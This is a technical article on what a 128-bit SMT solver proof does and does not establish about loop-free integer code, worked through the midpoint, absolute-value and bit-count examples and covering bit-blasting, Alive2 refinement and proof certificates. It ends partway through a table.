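# Bounded-width proofs and the small-scope hypothesis: how far a 128-bit proof supports trust in AI-written loop-free code

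## Loop-free programs, fixed-width integers and the small-scope hypothesis

A bounded-width proof is a proof, normally found by software, that a program gives the right result for every input of a fixed number of bits, such as 128. It doesn't cover other integer sizes, but programmers often want that assurance too, because the same code may run on 32-bit or 64-bit values, or in a language whose integers have no upper limit. The usual informal reason to trust a program beyond the checked inputs is the small-scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most errors show up on some small input. That claim is based on experience with human mistakes. It is less clear that the same pattern holds for mistakes made by AI systems, which sometimes write code with a checker accepting or rejecting each attempt.

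Loop-free programs are the easiest to prove in this way. They contain no loops or recursion, so each run executes at most a fixed number of instructions. They may still branch, but Gulwani, Jha and colleagues (2011) point out in *Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* that an if-then-else operator turns branching code into a straight line of instructions. Loop-free programs include the cores of many heavily used loops and many short bit-manipulating tricks whose correctness is hard to check by eye.

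Loops would add a second limit to the proof. A common way to check a loop automatically is to unroll it into k copies of its body. According to a University of Washington course on program checking, the result then covers only runs of up to k iterations, unless the tool can also show that longer runs never happen. A loop-free program needs no such k, so the only remaining bound is the width of its numbers.

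### Fixed widths and wraparound

Processors mostly compute on integers of a fixed size. A bit-vector is a value with a fixed number of bits, called its width, w. A bit-vector of width w has 2^w possible values. Read as unsigned integers, these run from 0 to 2^w − 1, so an 8-bit value lies between 0 and 255.

Adding two such values can produce a number too large for w bits. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for the solvers described below, the result then wraps around. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines addition at width w as converting both bit-vectors to natural numbers, adding them, and keeping the remainder after division by 2^w. At 8 bits, for example, 255 + 1 gives 0. Java's 32-bit and 64-bit integers wrap in a similar way without warning, so x + 1 is not always larger than x. According to the documentation of OpenJML, a verification tool for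 Java, programmers often ignore this possibility.

### The midpoint of two integers

A small task shows most of what can go right and wrong. Given two unsigned integers a and b, compute their midpoint, rounded down. Two loop-free programs for it are:

- Program A: (a + b) >> 1
- Program B: (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)

The operation >> 1 shifts every bit one place to the right, which halves an unsigned number and drops any remainder. AND keeps a 1 wherever both inputs have a 1, and XOR keeps a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. Program B therefore takes the bits that a and b share and adds half the value of the bits in which they differ.

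When a = 200 and b = 100 at 8 bits, the true sum of 300 does not fit, so the addition in program A gives 300 − 256 = 44, and the shift halves that to 22. In program B, the AND gives 64 and the XOR gives 172. Half of 172 is 86, and 64 + 86 is 150, the right answer.

Program A gives the wrong answer whenever a + b is at least 2^w, and the answer is then too low by exactly 2^(w−1), which is 128 at 8 bits. This happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit values, just under half. The proportion is similar at 32 or 128 bits, but every failing pair there contains at least one very large number, and people rarely try those by hand.

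*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this mistake in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, where it went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same error into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The faulty line computed the middle of an array by adding two positions and dividing by two. With 32-bit signed integers, the sum can overflow only when the array has roughly a billion or more elements. Bentley assumed in his proof that the line gives the average rounded down to the nearest integer, which holds for mathematical integers but fails for machine integers when the sum overflows.

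Program A returns zero for the 32-bit average of 2,147,483,648 with itself, but there are many working repairs. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022), a post by Raymond Chen, lists program A alongside program B and several other versions. One of them adds in 64 bits, where the sum of two 32-bit numbers always fits. Program B is also among the 25 bit-manipulation problems that Gulwani and colleagues used to test a tool that writes loop-free code automatically.

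### Specifications and solvers

A proof of correctness needs a specification, which defines "correct" with a formula relating a program's inputs to the outputs it may return. The specification for the midpoint is easy to put into words but also easy to get wrong in symbols. If someone wrote it as (a + b) >> 1 in plain 8-bit arithmetic, program A would be correct by definition, and program B would fail on 200 and 100 because it returns 150 instead of the specified 22.

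The sum in the specification has to be exact. One extra bit is enough, since two w-bit numbers add up to at most 2^(w+1) − 2. For a proof at 128 bits, the specification can widen a and b to 129 bits, add them, shift the sum right by one bit, and drop the top bit. NVIDIA's manual entry for *__nv_uhadd*, a library function that computes this midpoint at 32 bits, gives the formula (x + y) >> 1 and likewise specifies that the function avoids overflow in the intermediate sum.

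A specification can also restrict the inputs, and this can change which programs pass. Program A is one of Bloch's repairs for Java, (low + high) >>> 1, where >>> is Java's unsigned shift. It is correct in that setting because array positions are never negative, so both inputs are below 2^31 and their sum fits in 32 unsigned bits. Program A fails the midpoint specification if it covers all 32-bit inputs, but meets it if both inputs must be below 2^31.

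An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the checking. It takes a logical formula over integers, bit-vectors or similar data and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. Because correctness is a claim about all inputs and a solver looks for a single example, the usual method, as Gulwani and colleagues describe it, is to negate the correctness formula and give the negation to the solver. For the midpoint, the solver checks whether there are any a and b for which the program's output differs from the specified one. If it finds such a pair, anyone can run the program on this counterexample to confirm the failure. If it establishes that no such pair exists, the program is correct for every input at that width.

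Testing cannot offer this, as an example from the University of Washington course shows. A short function is meant to return the absolute value of a 32-bit signed integer. It negates the input if it is below zero and otherwise returns it unchanged. The specification requires only that the result is never negative. The solver Z3 finds the one input, among more than four billion, that violates this requirement. That input is −2,147,483,648, which has no positive counterpart at 32 bits, so negating it gives the same negative number back. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

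### Three meanings of "all inputs"

Suppose a solver has proved program B at 128 bits. Strictly, the proof shows that program B returns the midpoint of a and b, rounded down, for every a and b from 0 to 2^128 − 1, with addition modulo 2^128 and both values read as unsigned. Each input has 2^128 possible values, so the proof covers 2^256 pairs, or about 10^77. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 10^60 years to test them all. People naturally call such a result "correct for all inputs", which can mean any of three things.

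In its narrowest sense, it means all values at the proved width. The proof covers every pair of 128-bit values, so nobody has to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. But it holds only under the conditions in its statement, including that the values are unsigned. At 8 bits, the pattern 11111111 is 255 if unsigned and −1 if signed. Given that pattern and zero, program B returns 127, which is the correct midpoint of 255 and 0, rounded down. The midpoint of −1 and 0, rounded down, is −1, so the proof doesn't apply if a programmer reuses the code for signed numbers.

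"All inputs" may also mean all inputs at every width. Program B doesn't specify a width, and the same line of source code can run at 8, 32 or 64 bits depending on the types around it. But the SMT-LIB definitions of Barrett and colleagues require every bit-vector in the solver's formula to have a specific number as its width, so each query covers only the widths written into it.

A 128-bit proof leaves open whether a program is correct at narrower widths as well as wider ones. Every 64-bit number is also a 128-bit number, but 64-bit operations can give different results. At 128 bits, for example, Program A gives the correct midpoint for every pair of numbers below 2^64, because their sum fits. At 64 bits it fails on nearly half of those pairs. Gulwani and colleagues took this difference into account. Their tool searched for programs at short widths first, to save time, and then moved to longer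 ones until a candidate passed the check at 32 bits, the width they wanted.

The widest reading covers all mathematical integers, which have no largest value and never wrap around. Some languages, including Python, compute with such integers. Program A is then correct because the sum is always exact. Program B is correct too, with AND and XOR acting on the binary digits of numbers of any length. But program A is wrong at every fixed width, even one bit, where it gives 0 as the midpoint of 1 and 1. Bentley's binary search relied on an argument that was sound for unbounded integers, but the code ran at 32 bits. Someone who uses a 128-bit proof to draw a conclusion about unbounded integers makes the reverse inference, from a fixed width to integers of any size.

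Transfer is the step from correctness within the checked range to correctness outside it. A proof at 128 bits covers claims about 128-bit values without transfer, but it does not justify transfer to other widths or to unbounded integers.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Many people take that step because of a general idea about where errors lie. The idea goes back to Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to a line of tools for checking software designs. *Elements of Style* (Jackson and Damon, 1996) applied an early one, Nitpick, to the design of a word processor's style feature. Nitpick checked every possible case within finite bounds and displayed the first one that violated the stated property. Its successor was Alloy, a language for describing designs as sets of objects and relations between them, with an analyser that searches for violations.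 *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research* (Jackson, 2017) dates Alloy's first version to 1999.

Alloy limits its search because no algorithm can settle every question that its language can express, and the tool is meant to be fully automatic. The analyser runs "all small tests", as Jackson (2019) explains in *Alloy*. The user picks a scope, the bound within which the tool checks exhaustively. A scope of five means at most five objects of each type, such as network nodes, packets or identifiers. Even small scopes produce large searches. A single relation between five objects and five others has 2^25 possible values, and a modest design with five such relations has about 10^37 states. The analyser translates the whole problem into a formula about single bits, which a solver then searches.

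Jackson justifies stopping at five or so with what he named the small scope hypothesis. In his 2019 article, he states it as "most bugs can be demonstrated with small counterexamples". In his earlier book, *Software Abstractions* (2006), he argues that flaws in a design tend to arise because it mishandles some shape, such as a cycle in a network or two objects with the same name, and that this shape turns up in small instances as well as large ones.

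The small-scope hypothesis is a claim about where most errors appear. It gives no figure for "small", and it allows for designs whose only flaw needs six objects, or six hundred, to appear. Milicevic and Jackson (2012) note in *Preventing Arithmetic Overflows in Alloy* that a search that finds no counterexample in one scope does not rule out a counterexample in a larger one. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, call the hypothesis an empirical principle that cannot be formally proved. They show that even for Horn programs, which consist of simple if-then rules without negation, no algorithm can decide in every case whether passing all tests up to a given scope guarantees correctness. For some restricted classes of formulas, as Momtahan set out to show in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, there is a scope that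 has been proved large enough to check, so the hypothesis is not needed.

Jackson designed Alloy for lightweight formal methods, whose analysis aims to find bugs, whereas traditional formal methods aim to show that there are none. Catching "most" bugs serves Alloy's aim very well, but someone who reads a clean result as evidence that no bugs remain needs a stronger claim than "most".

Alloy's scope also counts objects, whereas the scope of a 128-bit proof is a width. The exception in Alloy is integers, for which the user sets a number of bits. According to the Alloy documentation, a setting of 4 yields the sixteen values from −8 to 7. With objects and relations, every small instance is also a legitimate instance of the unlimited design, so a counterexample at scope five is a real flaw. With integers that wrap around, a counterexample may be spurious. Milicevic and Jackson give the example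 of 3 + 1, which equals −4 at three bits, so the analyser reports a counterexample to the true statement that two positive integers have a positive sum. They changed Alloy to exclude cases that overflow.

An analysis of a loop-free program on machine integers has to include overflow, because overflow is part of what the program does. With overflow included, Jackson's reason for the hypothesis applies only in part. A five-node network can appear unchanged inside a fifty-node network, but 8-bit addition is not contained in 128-bit addition in the same way, because the two wrap at different points.

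Measuring scope by integer width instead of array length can also help. At 32 bits, Bloch's error appears only in arrays of about a billion elements or more. With four-bit signed integers, whose maximum is 7, an array of five elements is enough to reveal it. A search that reaches the last element adds 4 and 4, gets −8, halves it, and looks for position −4.

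## How a solver proves a loop-free program correct at one width

An SMT solver does not run the program it checks. It works on a formula that covers every possible run at once, and for loop-free code this formula is easy to build. Each instruction becomes an equation that defines one new value from earlier ones. Program B, the correct midpoint program, becomes four equations:

- n = a AND b
- x = a XOR b
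- h = x >> 1
- r = n + h

A branch becomes a single if-then-else equation, such as "r = −x if x < 0, otherwise x" for the absolute-value function.

The specification adds an equation that defines m as the exact midpoint, computed with one extra bit. The last line is the negated claim, r ≠ m, and the solver has to decide whether any values satisfy all the lines together.

Most solvers settle this by bit-blasting, which translates the bit-vector formula into one whose variables are single bits. A SAT solver then searches for values of those bits that make the formula true, or shows that there are none. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, 2024) describes bit-blasting as the dominant approach. The resulting formulas are very large, but SAT solvers can usually handle millions of variables.

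### The midpoint at two bits

At width 2 the inputs run from 0 to 3. Write a as the bits a₁a₀ and b as b₁b₀, with the lowest bit on the right. Addition then works as it does on paper, from right to left with a carry. Lean's *Init.Data.BitVec.Bitblast*, part of the library of the proof assistant Lean, contains the two rules for each position i:

- sumᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR carryᵢ
- carryᵢ₊₁ is 1 exactly when at least two of aᵢ, bᵢ and carryᵢ are 1

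The carry into the lowest position is 0, so the carry out of it, c, is a₀ AND b₀. The exact sum has three bits. Shifting it right drops the lowest bit and leaves the two bits of the correct midpoint.

Program A computes the same sum but keeps only its two low bits. This drops the top bit before the shift, so the upper bit of the result is always 0. Program B adds two smaller numbers, the AND and the shifted XOR. From left to right, the bits of the AND are a₁ AND b₁ and c, and the bits of the shifted XOR are 0 and a₁ XOR b₁. Applying the carry rules to this addition gives the last column of the table.

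| Result bit | Correct midpoint | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 if at least two of a₁, b₁, c are 1 | 0 | (a₁ AND b₁) XOR (c AND (a₁ XOR b₁)) |
| Lower | a₁ XOR b₁ XOR c | a₁ XOR b₁ XOR c | a₁ XOR b₁ XOR c |

The lower bits of r and m always agree, so r and m can differ only in their upper bits. For program A, the upper bits differ whenever at least two of a₁, b₁ and c are 1. A SAT solver might choose a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0, which means a = b = 2. The sum 2 + 2 then wraps around to 0, and program A returns 0 instead of 2. Program A fails on six of the sixteen input pairs, including this one.

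For program B, if a₁ and b₁ are equal, the upper bit has that same value in both formulas. If they differ, it equals c in both. No assignment makes r differ from m, so the formula is unsatisfiable and program B is correct for all sixteen pairs.

A SAT solver reaches such a conclusion by a more uniform kind of case-splitting. It works on clauses. Each clause is a list of bits and negated bits, at least one of which must be true. A bit-blaster typically builds a circuit of AND gates and negations first, then writes three clauses for each AND gate. For a gate g that computes p AND q, the clauses are "not g, or p", "not g, or q" and "g, or not p, or not q". The solver tries a value for some bit and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination of values that caused it. If it derives the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the formula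 is unsatisfiable.

At 128 bits the procedure is the same, with 128 copies of the carry rules instead of two. But the solver may run out of time or memory, and a timeout is not evidence for or against the program. SCHWARZ (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026), a verification tool in which a language model proposes proof steps, accepts a step only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and treats both "unknown" and a timeout as failures.

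### Refinement and undefined behaviour

Compiler developers use the same procedure to check rewrites, which replace a short instruction sequence with a more efficient one. The old code is the specification for the new code. Alive2, a tool by Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), does this for LLVM, the compiler infrastructure which is used to build many C, C++ and Rust programs.

Requiring the old and new code to give the same result on every input would be too strict. Some LLVM operations have no defined result for certain inputs, and compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. Lopes and colleagues argue that a checker that ignored this freedom would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

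Alive2 therefore checks refinement, a one-way relation between old code and new. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set out the definition using two kinds of undefined behaviour. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, permits the program to do anything at all. Poison is a milder form: an ill-defined value that spreads to whatever the program computes from it. An addition can produce poison if the code promises that it will not overflow and it does. The new code refines the old code if, for every input:

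- where the old code triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new code may do anything;
- where the old code returns poison, the new code may return any value, or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- where the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value without triggering immediate undefined behaviour.

The midpoint programs show why the direction of replacement matters. In LLVM, a programmer or compiler can mark an addition "nuw" ("no unsigned wrap"), which makes it yield poison on overflow. If program A's addition has this mark, a compiler may replace program A with program B. The two programs agree whenever the sum fits. When it doesn't, as with the 8-bit inputs 200 and 100, program A returns poison, so program B's answer of 150 is acceptable. The opposite replacement is invalid because it would turn 150 into poison. Without the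 mark, neither replacement is valid, because program A returns 22 for these inputs, which is wrong but not poison.

A refinement proof thus compares a new program with an older one, so any mistake in the older one counts as correct behavior. If the old code is the unmarked program A, Alive2 will correctly reject program B as a replacement, even though only program B computes midpoints.

LLVM has also had a third kind of undefined value, "undef", which can differ each time the program uses it. In an example from the blog post *Alive2 Part 3*, a compiler replaces a left shift of x by one place with x + x. When x is undef, the shift always gives an even number, but x + x reads undef twice and can get two values whose sum is odd, so the replacement is incorrect. Liao and colleagues report that LLVM has since deprecated undef, and their tool does not support it.

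### Why multiplication and division are expensive

How hard a program is for a solver to check depends more on which operations it uses than on how many instructions it has. A bitwise AND at width w needs w gates. A shift by a fixed distance needs none, because it only relabels bits. An addition needs one carry step per bit.

Multiplying two variables takes a much larger circuit. Lean bit-blasts x · y as repeated addition, adding a copy of x shifted to the position of each 1 in y. An AND gate combines each bit of x with each bit of y to produce a partial product. The full product needs w² partial products, which is 1,024 at 32 bits and 16,384 at 128. Machine multiplication usually keeps only the lowest w bits of the product, which needs about half as many, 528 and 8,256. The circuit must then add the partial products together. For division, Lean uses a circuit that shifts and subtracts once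 for each bit of the quotient, as in long division.

| Operation at width w | Growth of the circuit | Outlook at 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, XOR | proportional to w | easy |
| Shift by a fixed distance | no gates | easy |
| Addition, subtraction, comparison | proportional to w | usually feasible |
| Product of two variables | proportional to w² | depends on the claim |
| Division or remainder by a variable | proportional to w² | depends on the claim, often infeasible |

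The circuit's size explains only part of the difficulty, since a few tens of thousands of gates is small for a SAT solver. Bit-blasting also hides the algebra that would make a proof short. Liao and colleagues give the example of replacing the test (x / y) · y ≤ x with "true", where x and y are unsigned and the division rounds down. The proof takes one line of algebra. If q is the quotient and r the remainder, then x = q · y + r, so q · y = x − r ≤ x. A SAT solver is given a division circuit that feeds a multiplication circuit, and has to derive this relation from individual bits. Alive2 gave no answer at 32 bits in two hours. Trivet, the tool that Liao and colleagues built, proved the same 32-bit case in 339 seconds by having a language model write a proof for Lean to check.

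Their wider comparison shows how abruptly the difficulty can rise. They ran Alive2 on 30 valid loop-free rewrites at fixed widths. They chose half because Alive2 could prove them within its standard ten-second limit, and it proved each of these in less than a second. They chose the other half to be hard, with operations such as multiplication and division at common widths such as 32 and 64 bits. Alive2 proved only five of those 15, with a limit of two hours each. Because of this selection, the total of 20 out of 30 is not a typical success rate. The abrupt rise in difficulty is consistent with an earlier result from Alive2's developers, who got less than 5% more answers by raising the time limit from one minute to five.

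Finding mistakes was easier than proving rewrites correct, because one failing input refutes a rewrite, while a proof must rule out failure on every input. Alive2 found counterexamples for 29 of 30 invalid fixed-width rewrites, with a median time of about a tenth of a second. A solver can therefore be very useful for catching errors in arithmetic code, even if it could not prove a correct version of that code.

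### Widths in unary and in binary

The worst-case complexity of these queries depends on the notation used for bit widths. In unary, a width of 128 takes 128 symbols. Bit-blasting then produces a SAT formula only polynomially longer than the original, and deciding whether a quantifier-free bit-vector formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, like SAT.

SMT-LIB writes widths as decimal numbers, which are as compact as binary ones for this purpose. The width 128 takes three digits, and adding six more makes it 128 million. The bit-blasted formula can therefore be exponentially longer than the original, and the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it in exponential time, is known to be strictly larger than NP.

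Both results describe how the worst case grows, so neither establishes whether a particular 128-bit query is feasible. In practice, feasibility at that fixed width depends heavily on the mix of operations and little on the notation.

### Keeping the arithmetic whole

Several recent methods postpone or avoid bit-blasting. *Bit-Precise Reasoning via Int-Blasting* (Zohar, Irfan and colleagues, 2022) translates bit-vector formulas into integer formulas. Each w-bit variable becomes an integer from 0 to 2^w − 1. Addition and multiplication become integer addition and multiplication, with the result taken modulo 2^w. A right shift becomes division by a power of two.

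Bitwise operations are awkward to translate. The translation keeps AND as a special function and expresses OR and XOR in terms of it. For program B, let n be a AND b. The rules turn a XOR b into (a + b − 2n) mod 2^w, where the mod has no effect because the value already fits in w bits. Program B halves this value, rounding down, which gives the midpoint minus n, and then adds n back. The algebra takes three short steps at any width, but the solver still needs some facts about the bits of n, for example to show that a + b − 2n fits in w bits.

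To test the method, Zohar and colleagues generated 5,491 pairs of expressions that are equivalent at 4 bits. They checked each pair for equivalence at ten widths from 16 to 8,192 bits, with a limit of five minutes per query. Their best integer method solved 47,071 of the 54,910 queries, while the best bit-blasting solver, Bitwuzla, solved 37,297. The integer method took the lead at 128 bits on queries without AND, at 512 bits on queries with it, and at 256 bits on the whole set.

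The integer methods also did better on 35 queries about smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often use 256-bit numbers. They solved 24 in a total of 232 seconds, while Bitwuzla solved 16 and another solver, Yices, solved nine. The order was reversed on 41,713 standard benchmarks, few of which have widths above 64 bits. Yices solved 41,228 and the best integer method solved 35,035. It therefore makes sense to try both approaches on a 128-bit program.

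Niemetz and colleagues later added a different method to Bitwuzla. The method replaces each product, quotient or remainder of 32 bits or more with an unknown value, and adds simple facts about that value only when they are needed, such as the fact that a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. If the simplified formula is unsatisfiable, so is the original. If the solver finds a solution, it checks whether the unknown values match the real arithmetic. If they do not, it adds a fact that excludes the false solution and tries again. It uses bit-blasting as the last resort.

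With a limit of 20 minutes per check, this method solved 14,142 of 15,000 equivalence checks at widths from 16 to 8,192 bits. Ordinary Bitwuzla solved 11,961, and an integer translation solved 7,974. Across all the benchmarks this method solved, it had to bit-blast 37% of the multiplications it had replaced, 13% of the divisions and 2% of the remainders. For the other operations, it needed only general facts or a few specific values. This suggests that proving a 128-bit program with multiplication correct may be feasible if its correctness depends on simple properties of the product.

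Special-purpose algebra can go further for a narrow class of problems. In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) proved that 192 hardware multipliers with 64-bit inputs and 128-bit outputs are correct. They represented each gate as a polynomial, with p AND q as p · q and NOT p as 1 − p, and used a SAT solver only for parts that the algebra handled badly. Lean checked each theorem in under seven minutes. The method relies on knowing that the circuit should multiply, so it does not directly apply to arbitrary programs that contain multiplication.

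Another response to a timeout is to use more hardware. In *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob*, Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) connected Bitwuzla to a platform that spreads SAT solving over many processors. Lowering the width instead needs less computing power, but the proof then covers only the lower width.

### What a user of the proof has to trust

Running the program on a counterexample can confirm it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" by itself provides no evidence to check, and a faulty solver could return it for a formula that has a solution. Researchers found such errors, known as soundness bugs, when they tested the solvers Z3 and CVC4 on large numbers of automatically generated formulas.

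One safeguard is to run several solvers on the same query. Niemetz and colleagues did this for 66 of the facts that their method uses, checking each at every width from 1 to 256 bits. Four solvers ran on the 16,896 queries for a total of 1,112 days of processor time, an average of about 24 minutes per solver per query. At least one solver finished each query, and no two solvers gave conflicting answers. This is good evidence that the answers were right, though different solvers can share components, as Yices and cvc5 did in the tests by Zohar and colleagues, where both used the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

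The same check shows that the solver itself can make a proof depend on transfer from smaller widths to larger ones. Niemetz and colleagues considered the results up to 256 bits enough to be confident at larger widths, and left a general proof to future work. A 128-bit proof that uses these facts stays within the range they checked, but a 512-bit proof assumes that the facts also hold at 512 bits.

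A stronger safeguard is a certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a much simpler program can check. An LRAT certificate lists the clauses that the SAT solver added, ending with the empty clause, and identifies the earlier clauses that justify each one. The checker follows these hints and does not have to search. If a bug in the SAT solver produces a false proof, a correct checker will reject it.

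However, the certificate covers only the clauses, and Kaufmann and Saccomani point out that it does not establish what they mean. If a faulty translator dropped the extra bit from the midpoint specification, program A would match the mistranslated specification by definition. The SAT solver would produce a valid certificate, the checker would correctly accept it, and the wrong program would pass.

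Verified bit-blasting closes this gap between the bit-vector formula and the clauses. Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, present bv_decide, a tool inside Lean with a proof of its own correctness. A user states a theorem about bit-vectors of a known width, and bv_decide negates and simplifies it. A verified algorithm translates the result into a circuit and then into clauses. CaDiCaL searches for a solution, by default for at most ten seconds. If it finds one, the user sees a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it returns an LRAT certificate. A checker, itself proved correct in Lean, then validates the certificate.

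Lean normally accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small central program, has checked every step. But bv_decide runs its certificate checker as compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. According to Lean's documentation, users therefore have to trust the Lean compiler as well as the kernel. They don't have to trust CaDiCaL, because an error there would show up in the certificate.

Solvers that provided this extra assurance used to solve clearly fewer queries. CoqQFBV, an earlier verified bit-blaster, solved 88.7% of 6,861 competition queries with certificates, while Bitwuzla solved 98.2% without them. Böving and colleagues report that bv_decide proves more of the standard SMT-LIB benchmarks than CoqQFBV. They also used bv_decide to check more than 7,000 statements extracted from LLVM.

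A verified tool can even outperform an ordinary solver when given the problem in a suitable form. In *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean*, Pertseva, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied code for a cryptographic system that represents bitwise OR through arithmetic modulo a prime. They translated the arithmetic into bit-vectors inside Lean and passed the result to bv_decide, which verified the code for inputs of up to 32 bits within five minutes. Under the same limits, the solver cvc5 reached only 3 bits, or 9 when they left out a range check. Much of this advantage came from the translation, since cvc5 worked directly on the arithmetic modulo a prime.

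No certificate can show that the original formula describes the real program. For example, dividing any w-bit number by zero in SMT-LIB gives 2^w − 1, the largest w-bit value. The claim (x / y) · y ≤ x is true in SMT-LIB even when y is 0, because (2^w − 1) · 0 is 0. In LLVM the same division is immediate undefined behaviour, and in Python it raises an exception. A tool that copied the division into SMT-LIB could prove a result for an input on which the program crashes, so a sound tool has to add the condition that y is not zero, or model the undefined behaviour as Alive2 does.

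Even the definition of a language can be unclear or wrong. When Alive2's developers ran it on LLVM's own unit tests, they reported 47 new compiler bugs. Their work also led to eight patches to the LLVM Language Reference, the official description of what LLVM code means.

Compiler bugs like those 47 can change what a program does after someone has proved it correct in its source language. Alive2 can check many of the changes that LLVM makes to its own intermediate code. The earlier translation from C or Rust into that code and the later translation into machine instructions need separate checks.

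## Why a proof at one width can fail at another

A program with a valid 128-bit proof can give wrong answers at 64, 129 or 256 bits, even if the solver, specification and compiler have no errors, because the effect of its operations changes with the width. This can happen in five main ways: the arithmetic may be too narrow or too wide for the inputs, a constant may suit only one width, a running total may outgrow the space reserved for it, the result may depend on a numerical pattern in the width w, or the program may mix several widths.

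### Arithmetic that is too narrow or too wide

The midpoint program A, (a + b) >> 1, is the simplest example. It is correct for 64-bit inputs if it adds them in 128 bits, but not if it adds them in 64 bits.

Extra width can also break a program that relies on wraparound. A common test for overflow adds two unsigned numbers and checks whether the sum is smaller than one of them. At 8 bits, 200 + 100 gives 44, which is less than 200, so the test correctly detects an overflow. If the addition uses 16 bits, the sum is 300 and the test misses the overflow, although 300 doesn't fit in the 8-bit variable meant to hold it. C programmers can run into this because C converts 8-bit operands to its ordinary integer type, usually 32 bits wide, before adding them.

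An error of this kind caused a serious security flaw in Cranelift, the compiler inside Wasmtime. Wasmtime runs WebAssembly programs and is meant to keep them out of the rest of the computer's memory. In WebAssembly, a left shift of a 32-bit address keeps only the lowest 32 bits. According to *CVE-2023-26489*, a summary of the flaw by the security company Wiz, Cranelift merged shifts of one to three places into the address calculation of x86-64 processors, which uses 64 bits, so the upper bits stayed in the result. Shifting the largest 32-bit address, 4,294,967,295, by three places should give 4,294,967,288, but the merged version gave 34,359,738,360.

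With the largest offset added, the address could lie 36,507,222,004 bytes past the start of the program's memory, a figure given in GCVE's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023). A WebAssembly program could therefore read and write memory that did not belong to it. OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) lists the severity as 9.9 out of 10. The same merging would have been correct for a 64-bit shift.

### Constants that fit one width

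At 128 bits, x >> 127 returns the top bit of x because it discards the other 127 bits. At 256 bits, it keeps the upper 129 bits. For example, if x is 2^128, it returns 2, although the top bit is 0.

At 64 bits, a shift by 127 exceeds the width of the number, and the result depends on the language. SMT-LIB defines the result as 0, which is wrong whenever the top bit is 1. In LLVM the result is poison. Java uses only the lowest six bits of the shift distance for a 64-bit value, so 127 becomes 63 and its unsigned shift happens to give the right answer.

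The fix is to write x >> (w − 1). Mukherjee and Regehr (2024) call such a width dependence incidental because a version that works at every width exists. Their tool, Hydra, generalizes rewrites that handle one specific case. They found that literal constants are the most common source of incidental width dependence. In one rewrite from LLVM's issue tracker, Hydra replaced a shift by 31 on a 32-bit value with a shift by w − 1.

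Other rewrites work only at a particular width. Replacing x · y with x AND y is correct at one bit, where both expressions give 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. At two bits, 2 · 1 is 2, but 2 AND 1 is 0, and changing constants cannot fix the mismatch.

In a loop-free program, the number of instructions is also a constant. One way to count the zeros above the highest 1 in a number is to copy that 1 into every lower position and count the zeros that remain. LLVM does the copying by ORing x with x >> 1, then repeating this on the result with shifts of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Five steps are enough for 32 bits, but 64 bits need a sixth, with a shift of 32. If the five-step program is run at 64 bits with x = 2^63, the lower 32 bits stay 0 and the program returns 32 instead of 0. LLVM avoids this error by generating a separate sequence for each width, with as many steps as it needs.

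Sometimes a new width also needs a different constant, one that can't be written as a simple expression in w. One of LLVM's methods for finding the lowest 1 bit in a number multiplies by a constant and looks up the answer in a table. LLVM has one constant for 32 bits and another for 64, and it does not use the method at any other width.

### A bit count that fails for one input at 256 bits

The standard loop-free bit count is a less obvious case. It returns the number of 1s in x, and nothing in its code looks specific to one width. LLVM generates it for processors without a bit-count instruction, and the Linux kernel has a 32-bit version, available in Bootlin's source browser.

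The constants below are in hexadecimal, marked by 0x, and each digit stands for four bits. The dots mean the pattern repeats across the whole width.

1. p = x − ((x >> 1) AND 0x55…55)
2. q = (p AND 0x33…33) + ((p >> 2) AND 0x33…33)
3. v = (q + (q >> 4)) AND 0x0F…0F
4. result = (v · 0x01…01) >> (w − 8)

The first line replaces each pair of bits with the number of 1s in it. A pair with upper bit s and lower bit t has the value 2s + t, and subtracting s leaves s + t. The second line adds neighbouring pairs, so each group of four bits holds the count of 1s originally in that group. The third adds neighbouring groups of four and clears the leftover bits, so each byte of v holds the number of 1s in the corresponding byte of x.

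The 8-bit number 11101101 splits into the pairs 11, 10, 11 and 01, which contain 2, 1, 2 and 1 ones. Each half therefore contains 3 ones, and the whole byte contains 6.

The fourth line adds the counts of all the bytes. A 32-bit word has four counts, c₀ to c₃ from right to left. Multiplying v by 0x01010101 adds four copies of v, each shifted one byte further left than the last. Any bits that move past the top are lost.

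| Copy of v | Top byte | Third byte | Second byte | Lowest byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | c₃ | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ |
| Shifted by 1 byte | c₂ | c₁ | c₀ | 0 |
| Shifted by 2 bytes | c₁ | c₀ | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by 3 bytes | c₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
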